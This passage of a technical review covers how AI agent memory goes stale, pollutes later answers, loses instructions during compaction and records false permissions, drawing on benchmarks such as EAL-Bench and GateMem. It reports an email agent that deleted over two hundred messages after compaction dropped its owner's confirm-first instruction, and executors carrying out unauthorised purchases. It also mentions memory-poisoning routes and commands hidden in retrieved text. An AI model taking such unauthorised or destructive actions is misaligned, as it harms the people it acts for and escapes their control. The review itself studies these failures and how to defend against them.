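| LightMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
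| CUPMem, with GPT-4o-mini | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

Models that can state that a memory is obsolete often still act on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change in 92% of Type I scenarios and adapted its advice in 71%. Both rates come from the same scenarios, so it recognised the change but failed to adapt in at least 21% of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figure is at least 37%. If the deployment assistant behaves like this, it could correctly tell an auditor that releases now need two reviewers and then approve the payment fix with one.

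The scores for rejecting a false premise are harder to interpret. The question is the latest text in the conversation, so a user who writes "since I ride every day" may have recovered from the broken leg. Some of the intended inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, though the user might be on holiday.

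The plain models failed even though they had both conversations in their context. LightMem, a memory system, had to retrieve the new message. When the question mentioned the old belief, LightMem included the new evidence among its top 20 results in 77.5% of cases, but ranked the old evidence first in 84–88% of cases. When the question mentioned neither message, the old evidence came first in only 25.5%. This fits the explanation that similarity depends on the wording of the question. Even when LightMem had retrieved the new evidence for these neutral questions, 78.6% of the answers failed, so ranking was not the only problem.

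LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it stored the new message. It recalled the matching old record in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those records as needing an update. CUPMem, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built, does more at this step. When a new message arrives, an LLM looks for old records that it might affect, including records on other subjects, and decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one. Overall accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 8.7% to 68.0%.

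CUPMem still adapted its advice less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on its own. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) traces such failures to how the model writes its answer and proposes checking each draft for assumptions based on facts that have changed.

### When the newer text is the wrong choice

Always following the latest statement would also cause mistakes. For example, an engineer who missed the March announcement might write in May that releases need one reviewer. Her message is newer than the two-reviewer rule, but she has no authority to change that rule.

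*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of conflict. In a dynamic conflict, the user's situation changes. In a static conflict, a later statement contradicts a fixed fact, such as a birthplace, and the original fact is correct. In a conditional conflict, both statements are true under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The benchmark simulates 12 users over four years, with about 204,000 tokens of conversation each, and includes similar facts about the users' friends and relatives as distractors.

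| Memory system | Dynamic: correct record retrieved | Dynamic: correct answer | Static: correct answer | Conditional: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 78% | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| Memobase | 59% | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| Letta | 54% | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| MemOS | 55% | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| A-Mem | 52% | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 20% | 12% | 19% | 77% |

LangMem was best at following changes and among the worst at keeping fixed facts and conditions, so a system that updates readily may also overwrite things it should keep. Most wrong answers came after the system failed to retrieve the right record. For LangMem's dynamic conflicts, however, the larger problem was the model not using the record it had retrieved.

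Memobase and Mem0 score far lower on MemConflict than their 89.7% and 66.7% on LongMemEval, even though the updates in MemConflict are explicit. The two tests differ in length, distractors and perhaps the underlying model, so a high score on one is weak evidence that a product handles updates well in general.

The static results also call for caution. Two contradictory statements about a birthplace can't both be true, but the later one might be a correction. Unless the conversation makes clear which statement is wrong, a system can't know that the benchmark treats the original as true. It could at least report the conflict. In an experiment in *StateFuse* (2026), agents could verify conflicting records before acting. They always succeeded when the store showed them the contradiction, but acted confidently and wrongly in 40% of cases when it showed only the latest value.

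Age is also a poor test when the question is about the past, like the auditor's question about a February release. The scoring rules in *PACMI* (2026) treat presenting an outdated memory as current as an error, but allow using it as evidence about the past.

Old records can also become current again. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt to a changing environment using the history in their context. They point out that old experience can mislead an agent after conditions change and help it again when earlier conditions return. If the company goes back to one reviewer in September, an assistant that deleted everything about the January arrangement will have lost useful experience of how it worked.

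### Longer contexts and stronger models

Stronger models from the same family usually do better. On STALE, overall accuracy rises from 22.4% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 55.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 14.6% to 31.3% between the two Qwen3.5 models. But GPT-5.4 scored half as high as Qwen3.5-27B, so general ability doesn't guarantee good results. The newest model in the comparison dates from March 2026, and later ones may do better.

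*TRACE* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. Its system for checking whether memories are valid, running on a Gemini model, scored about 91% and 90% in two of the paper's three groups of Type II scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on Type II in the original tests. But the paper's "Static" baseline also scored 78% and 70% in those two groups, so much of the difference may come from the model or the set-up.

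Putting the whole history in a longer context ensures that the new message is included, but the additional text can reduce accuracy. When Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the current statement was present every time. The model's accuracy also fell, from 69% to 58%, when it had a longer history to search. Tao and colleagues found that all six memory systems did worse with longer histories and when more sessions separated the conflicting statements.

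An application could also skip stored memories and have the model re-read the current source documents for each task. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared the two approaches using intensive-care records in which one medication order changed. Two seven-billion-parameter models listed the new dose strength for all 13 patients when they re-read the documents, and for eight or nine when they used notes that the system had rebuilt or repaired. The new value was in the prompt each time a model left it out, so stale notes don't explain the difference. In a later confirmatory experiment, none of the four main tests found a significant difference.

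The models in these tests also had the order of the records to help them, which a deployed assistant may lack. Poikarayil and colleagues listed the statements from oldest to newest, and Chao and colleagues gave the plain models each history in chronological order. If an application sorts records by similarity and leaves out their dates, even a stronger model can't recover that order.

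## The system's own answers, summaries and notes

Each time an engineer sends the deployment assistant a new message, the application puts the assistant's earlier answers back into the prompt. If the session grows too long, the application may replace part of it with a summary, and at the end the assistant may save notes for later sessions. The system wrote all of this text itself, but the text can still carry an early mistake into later answers, omit a restriction the user set, or record a permission nobody gave.

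### Earlier answers in the same conversation

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues on tasks with known answers. They split each task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole task at once. Early on, the models misjudged what the user wanted, and they relied on their own mistaken answers in later turns.

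Most users don't hand over a task in pieces like this, so Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from logs. They had four models answer the users' later messages with either the full history or one of four shorter versions, and GPT-5 compared the answers in pairs. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the shorter history, including those that did slightly worse.

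| History the model received | Quality of the answer | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages, with a one-sentence summary of each answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages without the answers | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the current message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

One conversation illustrates why a summary can work better than the full answer. The user first asked for a function that divides a table of texts into segments, and three turns later for one that works on a single text. Given the full history, the model mostly reused its first function and never wrote the second. It wrote the second function correctly when a one-sentence summary replaced the old code.

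The answers in these histories came from the original logs, so the models were mostly reading another model's words. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own answers in the history, and two of the four models did better when those answers were removed.

To estimate how common pollution is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 of GPT-5.2's responses in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 responses (14.3%) in 59 conversations. The most frequent problems were keeping an earlier reading of the task (39 cases), reusing unsuitable code (30) and repeating a false fact (27). These figures are rough because a model labelled the responses, with an average confidence of about 0.75, and the researchers checked only some of the flagged cases.

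The test that replaced the earlier answers with filler is also less decisive because these errors, by definition, come from an earlier answer, so a judge would find few of them once those answers were gone. Tasks with a correct solution give better evidence that the earlier answers do harm. When Huang and colleagues removed the model's earlier answers on 103 mathematics problems that a simulated user revealed gradually, accuracy partly recovered.

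### When removing the answers does harm

GPT-5 classified 36.4% of later user messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history. It classified another 30.5% as concrete feedback on an earlier answer, such as asking for Python instead of Java. The remaining 33.1% referred to something earlier without giving such feedback. For example, a user who had asked for references wrote only that the second one wasn't working.

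Removing the answers made little difference for the new requests but lowered quality for the other two groups. Huang and colleagues tried to predict when a model needs its earlier answers, using a classifier that reads the conversation. Their filter kept over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% of the tokens. The saving is modest, and the classifier's $F_1$ of 0.61 suggests this need is hard to predict.

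Deleting the assistant's own messages can harm an agent much more than a chat assistant. *Agentic Context Management* reports that when these messages were removed on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools, every model's success rate fell to 0%. The messages held the only record of what the tools had returned. If the deployment assistant has just looked up the approvals for the payment fix, deleting its messages also deletes the result of that lookup.

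The same paper proposes a more selective method. One model call reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants. A second call checks the assistant's earlier work against this description, and if it finds a problem, the software discards the conversation and starts a new context from the description and the parts of the work that passed. On programming tasks chosen for their difficulty, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. On tau2-bench the method avoided the collapse to zero, but no version of it did better than keeping the full history.

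When the first call also included the assistant's answers, accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with no intervention. Telling the model to ignore those answers did not fully recover the lost accuracy. A model asked to check a conversation for misunderstandings may therefore repeat them unless the software withholds the text that caused them.

### Training a model to return to the user's words

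Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, tried to remove the problem through training. They first separated the effect of splitting a task from the effect of the model's own answers. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of mathematics problems when given the whole problem and 87.4% when given the pieces in a single message. It solved 65.9% when the pieces arrived over several turns, with its own answers in between. The user's information was the same each time, so most of the loss comes from the conversation itself.

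Their method, like RAISED, uses the original model as its own teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy that reads the complete problem $c$. The student reads the conversation $h$, including its own earlier guesses, and writes a final answer $\hat{y}$. At each token $t$ of that answer, training minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, \hat{y}_{<t})\big),$$

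where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's distribution over the next token, $\pi_0$ is the teacher's, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the part of the answer written so far. The student thus learns to continue its answer as it would have done without the guesses. Lin and colleagues apply this only to the final answer. Applying it to earlier turns would penalise the student for not knowing what the user had yet to say.

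Training on about 6,000 such pairs raised accuracy in conversations from 65.9% to 82.5% and left accuracy on complete problems at 90.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations produced no gain. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in conversations to 74.8%, and prompting the untrained model to start afresh before answering raised it to 72.8%.

The training data contained only mathematics, but the average score on five other kinds of task, including programming and database queries, rose from 36.9 to 49.8. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned only a technique specific to mathematics. The result also suggests that the model originally failed to generalise, since the prompts had always contained the information it needed. The gains varied between models. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by only 1.7 points on mathematics, but by 15.9 on the other tasks.

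Lin and colleagues also gave the models complete problems and inserted a wrong solution as if the assistant had written it earlier. The original model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%. A wrong answer presented as a hint from the user reduced the original model's accuracy to 63.1%. These results don't show whether the model gives more weight to its own text than to the user's, because the assistant's version was a solution and the user's was only a hint.

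A model trained this way might also learn to ignore earlier answers it needs. In one test where the final answer depended on an earlier assistant message, accuracy stayed at 82.5%, but Lin and colleagues describe this as a narrow check. Like RAISED, the method copies the original model's mistakes, in this case those it makes on complete prompts.

### Positions that change as text accumulates

A long conversation can change a model's behaviour even if it contains no factual errors. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, had them debate or read about it, and then asked again. The debates covered moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. They also tested the models' behaviour with tasks in which each available action implied a position.

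GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate with another model, and in 72.7% after another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade it with facts and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases after a debate, but its choice of action changed in 40.0%. A model's stated position is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. Stated positions tended to change in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

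Reading had smaller effects, with nobody trying to persuade the model. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed its answers to political survey questions in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. When the models did their own research on the same topics, the rates were 10.8% for Grok 4 and 1.7% for GPT-5.

A changed position isn't necessarily a worse one. Many moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, and a model that ignored every argument would be a poor adviser. Geng and colleagues also chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, so many were probably borderline. But the length of an argument shouldn't change what an assistant is allowed to do. An engineer who spends ten messages explaining why a small fix needs no second reviewer still has no authority to waive the rule. The experiments covered opinions and safety requests,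 not company rules, so they show only that an assistant could plausibly give way in such a case.

### Instructions lost in compaction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, many applications replace the older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary then becomes the model's only record of what the user said earlier.

In February 2026 an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but compaction removed that instruction. A more obedient model would not have prevented the deletion, because the instruction was no longer in the prompt. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) takes the case from a report in The San Francisco Standard. One press report can't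 establish how often this happens.

Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of the assistant's answers often work as well as the full answers, but they kept every user message in full. Their test therefore did not cover compaction that also shortens the user's messages. A condition such as "ask me first" is easy to drop in that process because it describes how to do the task rather than what the task is. An application could avoid this loss by copying the user's standing restrictions word for word into every new context.

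### Testing whether memory preserves permissions

Notes passed from one session to the next raise the same problem over a longer period. Cerruti and colleagues built the EAL-Bench benchmark to measure how well memory tracks changing permissions. A memory writer records permissions from a company's messages, and an executor later handles requests guided only by that memory. Ordinary software determines what is allowed by applying every valid grant, amendment and revocation to a ledger that neither the writer nor the executor can see.

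Write $S$ for the permissions truly in force, $M$ for the stored memory and $a$ for the requested action. $A(S, a)$ is 1 if the ledger permits the action and 0 if it doesn't, and $A_M(M, a)$ is 1 if the action looks permitted according to the memory. False authority has formed when

$$F = 1: \quad A(S, a) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ A_M(M, a) = 1.$$

It has propagated when the executor also performs exactly the requested action, for which Cerruti and colleagues write $G = 1$. Among unauthorised requests, the share in which both happen is

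$$P(F = 1, G = 1) = P(F = 1) \times P(G = 1 \mid F = 1).$$

The first factor measures the writer's errors, and the second measures how often the executor acts on them.

One of the benchmark's cases concerns catering.

1. An approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a vendor called TableWorks, up to $6,000.
2. The approver later narrows the permission to lunches.
3. A record in the company's business software lists the vendor under "lunches and reception refreshments". This is a purchasing category, and it gives nobody permission to buy anything.
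4. The writer copies the category into the stored permission.
5. The buyer asks for $6,000 of reception refreshments. The ledger forbids this, but the memory appears to allow it, so $F = 1$.
6. The executor places the order, so $G = 1$. If it had declined, $F$ would still be 1 but $G$ would be 0.

A second request is identical except that it is for lunches, which the ledger allows. Every unauthorised request in the benchmark has a matching authorised one, so a system can't score well by refusing everything.

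EAL-Bench contains 36 invented cases set in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, with 132 such pairs. Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as writers and two, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as executors. Both executors handled every request correctly when given a correct memory, so mistakes in the main tests probably came from the memory.

Executors carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the writer read the whole history at once and stored permissions as structured records. The rate rose to 23.5% when the writer still used structured records but saw only the previous memory and the newest batch of messages, as in a system that runs for months. Switching to free-text notes under this kind of updating lowered the rate to 12.8%, but about half of the free-text updates exceeded the size limit, and the executors completed fewer legitimate requests.

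With structured records and step-by-step updates, false authority formed for 25.9% of unauthorised requests in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance. The researchers then replayed some of these requests with the flawed memory and with a correct one. Executors performed the unauthorised action in 99.0% of the 390 trials with the flawed memory and in one of the 390 with the correct memory. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the memory caused the actions.

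Cerruti and colleagues wrote and refined the cases to be challenging, and each contains messages that could mislead a writer model, so the 45.4% doesn't estimate how often real systems fail. None of the writer models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the results may not hold for those companies' models.

### How false permissions enter without an attacker

The messages in EAL-Bench come from colleagues and software doing ordinary work, not from someone trying to plant a falsehood, and many repeat a figure that was once correct. In one procurement case, the real permission covered computing and storage up to $9,500. Two status messages then reported that a data migration had imported the original limit of $18,000. The writer raised the limit in its record to $18,000 and added managed support, and the executor placed two orders that nobody had authorised.

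To isolate the effect of such repetitions, the team generated 108 procurement histories in which an approver changes a permission. Within each group of three, the histories differed only in how many later messages, none from the approver, restated the old version. False authority formed for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four. Restatements clearly raised the rate, but the lower figure for four does not support the idea that each additional one raises it further.

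In the deployment example, a dashboard that still shows "required approvals: 1" in April could mislead the memory writer in the same way. If the writer then restored the January rule, the record would be dated April and look like the latest one.

Most cybersecurity failures instead came from failed memory updates. At one point in each history, the security duty officer issues a signed replacement for the whole list of permissions. The writer's update was often too large for the memory, or the software couldn't apply it. After two failed attempts, the software kept the old memory, including permissions the officer had just revoked. In a test with four of the writers, doubling the memory's size reduced unauthorised actions from 12.5% to 1.6%.

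The procurement and finance failures came mostly from the model that writes the memory. It was given the sender of each message, and also showing it the most similar earlier messages made no difference. The cybersecurity failures came partly from the software, which imposed the size limit and then kept using an outdated memory as if the update had succeeded.

Later updates rarely corrected these mistakes. In a separate test on procurement, 97–98% of incorrect memories were still incorrect after the next update. A writer that receives only its own earlier record and some new messages has little information that would reveal an error in the record.

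### The agent's own log

Agents also log their actions, and a memory writer may read those logs. After each request, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history stating what the executor had decided, and had the writer update its memory before the next request. A control group received the same number of updates, but with neutral notices in place of the log lines.

After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own log, compared with 4 based only on notices in the control group. In one case, the executor correctly refused to place a $5,700 order for a coffee service and passed it to a human for approval. The log recorded the refusal and the details of the order. The writer then treated that entry as evidence that the order was allowed, and stored a permission for that buyer, vendor, category and amount.

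Despite such cases, the log lines raised unauthorised actions only 2.7 percentage points above the control, while legitimate actions fell 14.3 points below it. In cybersecurity, the final memories also contained fewer genuine permissions (4.4 per case, compared with 5.8), though the researchers haven't traced which log lines caused the loss. The deployment assistant's note "released payment fix with one approval" could set a bad precedent, and the updates that such notes trigger might also remove a permission that engineers need.

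### Why a better executor does not help

When Cerruti and colleagues ran both executors on the same memories, the rates of unauthorised action differed by less than one percentage point in each domain. One would expect this from executors that already follow their memory closely. A false record can read exactly like a true one, so an executor that sees only the memory cannot tell them apart, just as the assistants that retrieved two undated rules could not tell which was current.

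The executor could still ask a human for approval, as those in EAL-Bench could, but nothing in a false record marks it as doubtful. An executor cautious enough to catch it would have to question genuine records too, and the memory would then save no work. Letting the executor open the messages that a record cites could help, since in the migration case none of them granted permission, but the benchmark doesn't allow this.

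Giving the executor the raw history instead of a memory isn't reliable either. The same two executors then made no unauthorised purchases in procurement, but they carried out 13.0% of unauthorised requests in finance and 33.6% in cybersecurity, the latter three times the rate with step-by-step structured memory. A short, correct list of permissions evidently helps an executor, so the difficulty is keeping the list correct.

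Unauthorised actions are less common when a better model writes the memories. Averaged over four kinds of memory, their rate ranged from 6.6% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the writer to 23.0% with Qwen-Plus. The researchers also had the models writing procurement memories produce eight candidates and choose the best, which reduced the rate from 11.3% to 8.5%. At least one of the eight was fully correct in 54.2% of cases, but the models chose a correct one in only 23.8%, apparently because they often could not identify it.

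### Four remedies and their costs

Cerruti and colleagues tested several changes to the step-by-step structured memory. The table gives the share of unauthorised requests that executors carried out, by domain and overall, followed by the share of legitimate requests they completed. The last row shows the result when the writer reads the whole history once, just before the request.

| Memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance | All unauthorised | All legitimate |
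|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step updates | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| With source filtering | 7.0% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 53.2% |
| Event log | 9.2% | 11.6% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 68.6% |
| With an instruction to the writer | 8.5% | 20.4% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 89.1% |
| Rebuilt after every third batch | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 95.2% |
| Whole history read at once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 95.7% |

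**Source filtering** deletes a stored permission unless every message it cites came from someone who may grant permissions. This removes most records based on a colleague's remark or a status line. But it also deletes valid permissions, because writers often cite such messages alongside the real grant. In procurement, the share of legitimate requests that went through fell from 96.2% to 12.8%. The filter made no difference in cybersecurity, where the false permissions had once been genuine and came from the right person.

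Suppose an assistant receives 900 legitimate requests and 100 unauthorised ones. At the overall rates in the table, filtering would stop about 16 more unauthorised actions and block about 359 more legitimate ones. That might be acceptable if the assistant makes large trades, but not if it orders lunch.

With **an event log**, the writer only has to report changes, such as a grant or a revocation. Ordinary software adds each report to a permanent log and works out which permissions are in force. The software made no errors when it received correct reports, but the writers left out many changes. A missed grant blocks legitimate work, and a missed revocation leaves an old permission active. In finance, executors completed only 24.4% of legitimate requests.

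The instruction is a single sentence that tells the writer to record only permissions granted by an authorised approver. It adds almost no overhead, and in procurement and finance it greatly reduced unauthorised actions without reducing legitimate ones. In cybersecurity it nearly doubled unauthorised actions, because the writers produced more updates that the software had to reject. Even with twice the memory, the rate of unauthorised actions was 8.2% with the instruction and 1.6% without it. A developer who tested the instruction only on procurement would not have seen this problem. Cerruti and colleagues don't know why the instruction has this effect.

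**Rebuilding** discards the memory after every third batch of messages and writes a new one from the full history. It was the only one of the four that reduced unauthorised actions in every domain, and legitimate actions stayed level or rose. The writer had to read between 1.2 and 3.0 times as much text. The finance result probably overstates the method's benefit, because every finance history ended on a rebuild.

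The effect of a rebuild depended heavily on its timing. In one run on the longer procurement cases, executors carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Without any rebuild they carried out 38.0%, and the difference between 48.1% and 38.0% may be due to chance. A company can't know in advance when somebody will repeat an old rule, so the safest time to rebuild is immediately before an important action. Rebuilding then takes more work as the history grows, and the company must have kept the original messages.

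## Admission: what may be stored and what may reach the model

Rebuilding a memory repairs it after a false permission has entered, while admission control tries to keep such text out. An application can apply an admission rule before it writes a record, when it searches the store, or when it assembles the prompt from the search results. The available information differs at each stage, so a rule that works at one may fail at another.

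### Three gates

**Before writing**, the software has the original message, its sender and the messages around it. This is the best time to check whether a record matches its source, because the source may be gone later. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) measures such checks by the contamination rate, the share of stored records that are incorrect:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{incorrect records in the store}}{\text{all records in the store}}.$$

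Suppose a memory writer proposes 100 records, 80 of them correct, and the gate admits 70 correct and 5 incorrect ones. The contamination rate, the share of admitted records that are incorrect, is 5 out of 75, or 6.7%. The gate's recall, the share of correct records it admits, is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Evaluating a gate requires both figures, because a gate that admitted only one record, a correct one, would have no contamination but a recall of 1.25%.

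A write gate would admit the January rule because it has to decide before the March announcement and before engineers ask about the rule. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) builds this limit into its benchmark by requiring an agent to store or discard each fact before any question about it arrives. If the gate discards something useful, no later gate can recover it unless the company kept the original.

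A write gate must also cover every route into the store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separates direct writes, in which the agent follows an instruction in some text to save something, from inferred writes, in which the model selects what to save. Inferred writes happen when a model applies a standing policy to new content, compacts a session or turns a finished task into a reusable skill. A gate that checks only explicit requests to remember something would miss a ticket comment that enters the store as part of a session summary.

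**At retrieval**, the software can check who is asking, what the question is and whether anyone has since marked the record as replaced. It can therefore exclude the January rule if that rule has been marked. But Shen and colleagues found that an agent's own note about an unsafe decision, stored as a current record, gets past a filter that removes revoked records. A retrieval gate also typically checks records one at a time, so it misses contradictions between them. Software can look for contradictions earlier, by filtering and reconciling the store between writing and retrieval. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) treats this stage as a separate point of intervention.

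**Before the prompt**, few enough records remain that a model can read them all together with the conversation. It can detect a conflict or classify a record as background rather than an instruction, but it can't compare a record with one that the search missed. If the search returns ten records and the March rule ranks eleventh, the model receives the January rule without the rule that contradicts it. This model also has to read untrusted text, which may contain a command aimed at it.

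### Excluding a record or lowering its score

Suppose the retrieval gate already knows that a record is inadmissible for the present question. It can remove the record before ranking, or keep it and subtract a penalty from its score. Shu writes the penalised score of record $i$ as

$$S_\lambda(i) = U_i - \lambda m_i,$$

where $U_i$ is the record's utility score, $m_i$ is 1 if the record is inadmissible and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the penalty.

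Let the January rule score 0.9 and the March rule 0.6, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and room in the prompt for one record. The January rule drops to 0.4, so the March rule goes in. Now the company installs new search software that gives the same ranking but reports scores ten times as large. The January rule scores 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and the March rule scores 6, so the lapsed rule wins. In general, multiplying the scores by $a$ defeats the penalty whenever

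$$a > \frac{\lambda}{U_{\text{bad}} - U_{\text{good}}},$$

which in this example is $0.5 / 0.3$, or about 1.67. Nothing would alert the company to the change.

The proof shows only that a fixed penalty can't guarantee exclusion on every scale. As Shu acknowledges, a developer can replace the raw scores with ranks between 0 and 1, which rescaling doesn't affect. A more practical weakness is that a low-scoring record still enters the prompt if there is room for it. For example, with two places available, both rules go in on either scale.

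Combining scores can likewise let an untrusted record through the write gate. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) combines several signals of a record's value into one score and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a gate gave equal weight to usefulness and trust in the source, and admitted records with an average above 0.5. A ticket comment with a usefulness of 0.95 and a trust of 0.1 would score 0.525 and be stored. If low trust should rule out a record however useful it looks, the gate needs to check trust separately.

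Shu used Memora, a benchmark in which users update and delete information, to compare excluding all forgotten records with penalizing them. Qwen3-8B answered each question with at most 12 records in its prompt. The penalty version scored every record by its recency rank, then subtracted a penalty from the scores of forgotten records. Shu tried ten penalties on 15 questions, chose 0.6, and then tested both versions on 185 others. The error is the average of how often current values were missing from the answer and how often forgotten values appeared in it.

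| | Exclusion | Penalty of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.04% | 19.66% |
| Current values included | 91.92% | 89.52% |
| Forgotten values kept out | 100% | 71.17% |

The rescaling proof can't explain this gap, because the penalty was applied to ranks. A more likely explanation is that the prompt had room for most of the forgotten records. It held 12 records, and the 200 questions had on average 5 current and 7.4 forgotten records each, so even a penalty that ranked every forgotten record last would usually have left most of them in the prompt. On the 15 trial questions, raising the penalty from 0.6 to 0.99 slightly increased the error, from 19.1% to 21.2%. A penalty combined with a minimum score could have removed the forgotten records, and Shu accepts that such a scheme can match exclusion.

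The experiment has other weaknesses. It replaced the planned main experiment, which Shu set aside because of its labelling and because one of its two benchmarks left no questions for choosing the penalty. Shu also settled the scoring method after seeing outputs for the 15 trial questions. The benchmark supplied the labels, so the 100% figure follows almost automatically from the design. Excluding records also frees space in the prompt and removes distractions, which alone may have improved the answers. Removing the forgotten records did not make the model lose current ones, which is a more informative result than the 100% figure.

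### Filtering by owner before ranking

Whether a record is admissible depends on the question as well as the record, as with the auditor's question about a February release. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a record as admissible if it belongs to the right person or project, policy permits its use, and its status fits the period the question concerns. The result of each test can be yes, no or unresolved. A record is admissible if all three results are yes and inadmissible if any is no. Otherwise it is unresolved, so a missing label doesn't count as permission.

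Ownership is the easiest of these to enforce. The system gets a namespace, a trusted identifier such as an account or project, from authentication and not from the text. It excludes everything outside that namespace before ranking by similarity. If the company's website team has a rule that one reviewer is enough, the payments team's assistant never retrieves that rule, however well it matches the engineer's question.

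Wang and colleagues tested this on 3,767 questions from two public benchmarks. The top 20 records contained 53.3% of the needed evidence, up from 43.2%. The search found at least 80% of that evidence for 31.1% of questions, up from 23.7%. The number of similarity calculations per question fell from 90,122 to 1,551.

The direction of the first two results was certain in advance because all the needed evidence lay in the right namespace, so removing other people's records could only move it up the ranking. The experiment shows how much evidence those records had displaced. Filtering after a search that returned 500 records found almost as much evidence (53.1%) but still needed all 90,122 calculations. Three models that answered a subset of the questions became 5.3 to 6.8 points more accurate with the filter, though much of that gain may come from having more evidence, not from the absence of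 inadmissible text.

Filtering by namespace doesn't separate the January and March rules, because both belong to the same team. It also depends on correct labels. When Wang and colleagues made 20% of the namespace labels missing, swapped or wrongly restrictive, filtering no longer consistently matched or beat the unfiltered search. Deciding access from recorded attributes is much older than LLMs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 guide to attribute-based access control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among the precedents for enforcing permissions before a model answers.

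They also tried gates that judged unlabeled records from their text alone. On 72 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 23.2% of the inadmissible records and discarded 5.9% of the records that the answer needed. Gemini 3.6 Flash caught 4.9% and discarded 2.0%. When the team required a gate to lose no more than 1% of the needed records, GPT-5.6 Sol met that limit only by keeping every record, and Gemini 3.6 Flash exceeded it at every threshold they tried.

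One would expect this if the text seldom mentions who owns it or which policy covers it. But the labels for prohibited records may also be unreliable, which would make it hard for a model to do well at finding them. Two human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on ownership (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but barely better than chance on whether policy prohibited a record (0.08).

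### Memory shared by several people

A shared assistant has to check who is asking as well as who wrote the record. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with 91 simulated histories from hospitals, offices, education and households, each with about 13 people in different roles. For example, a patient's relative may learn when an appointment is but not see the laboratory results. The people also change permissions and ask the assistant to forget things as the history goes on. The benchmark's overall score is

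$$U \times (1 - A) \times (1 - F),$$

where $U$ is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers fully. $A$ is the share of access tests in which it reveals protected information or fails to restrict its answer, and $F$ is the failure rate on deleted information. Because the score multiplies the three parts, an assistant can't make up for leaks by being helpful. The table shows $U$ and $A$ for GPT-5.4 with four kinds of memory.

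| Memory | Hospital: requests answered | Hospital: access failures | Office: requests answered | Office: access failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Plain retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Retrieval with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |
| Mem0 | 38.1% | 28.1% | 40.3% | 16.4% |

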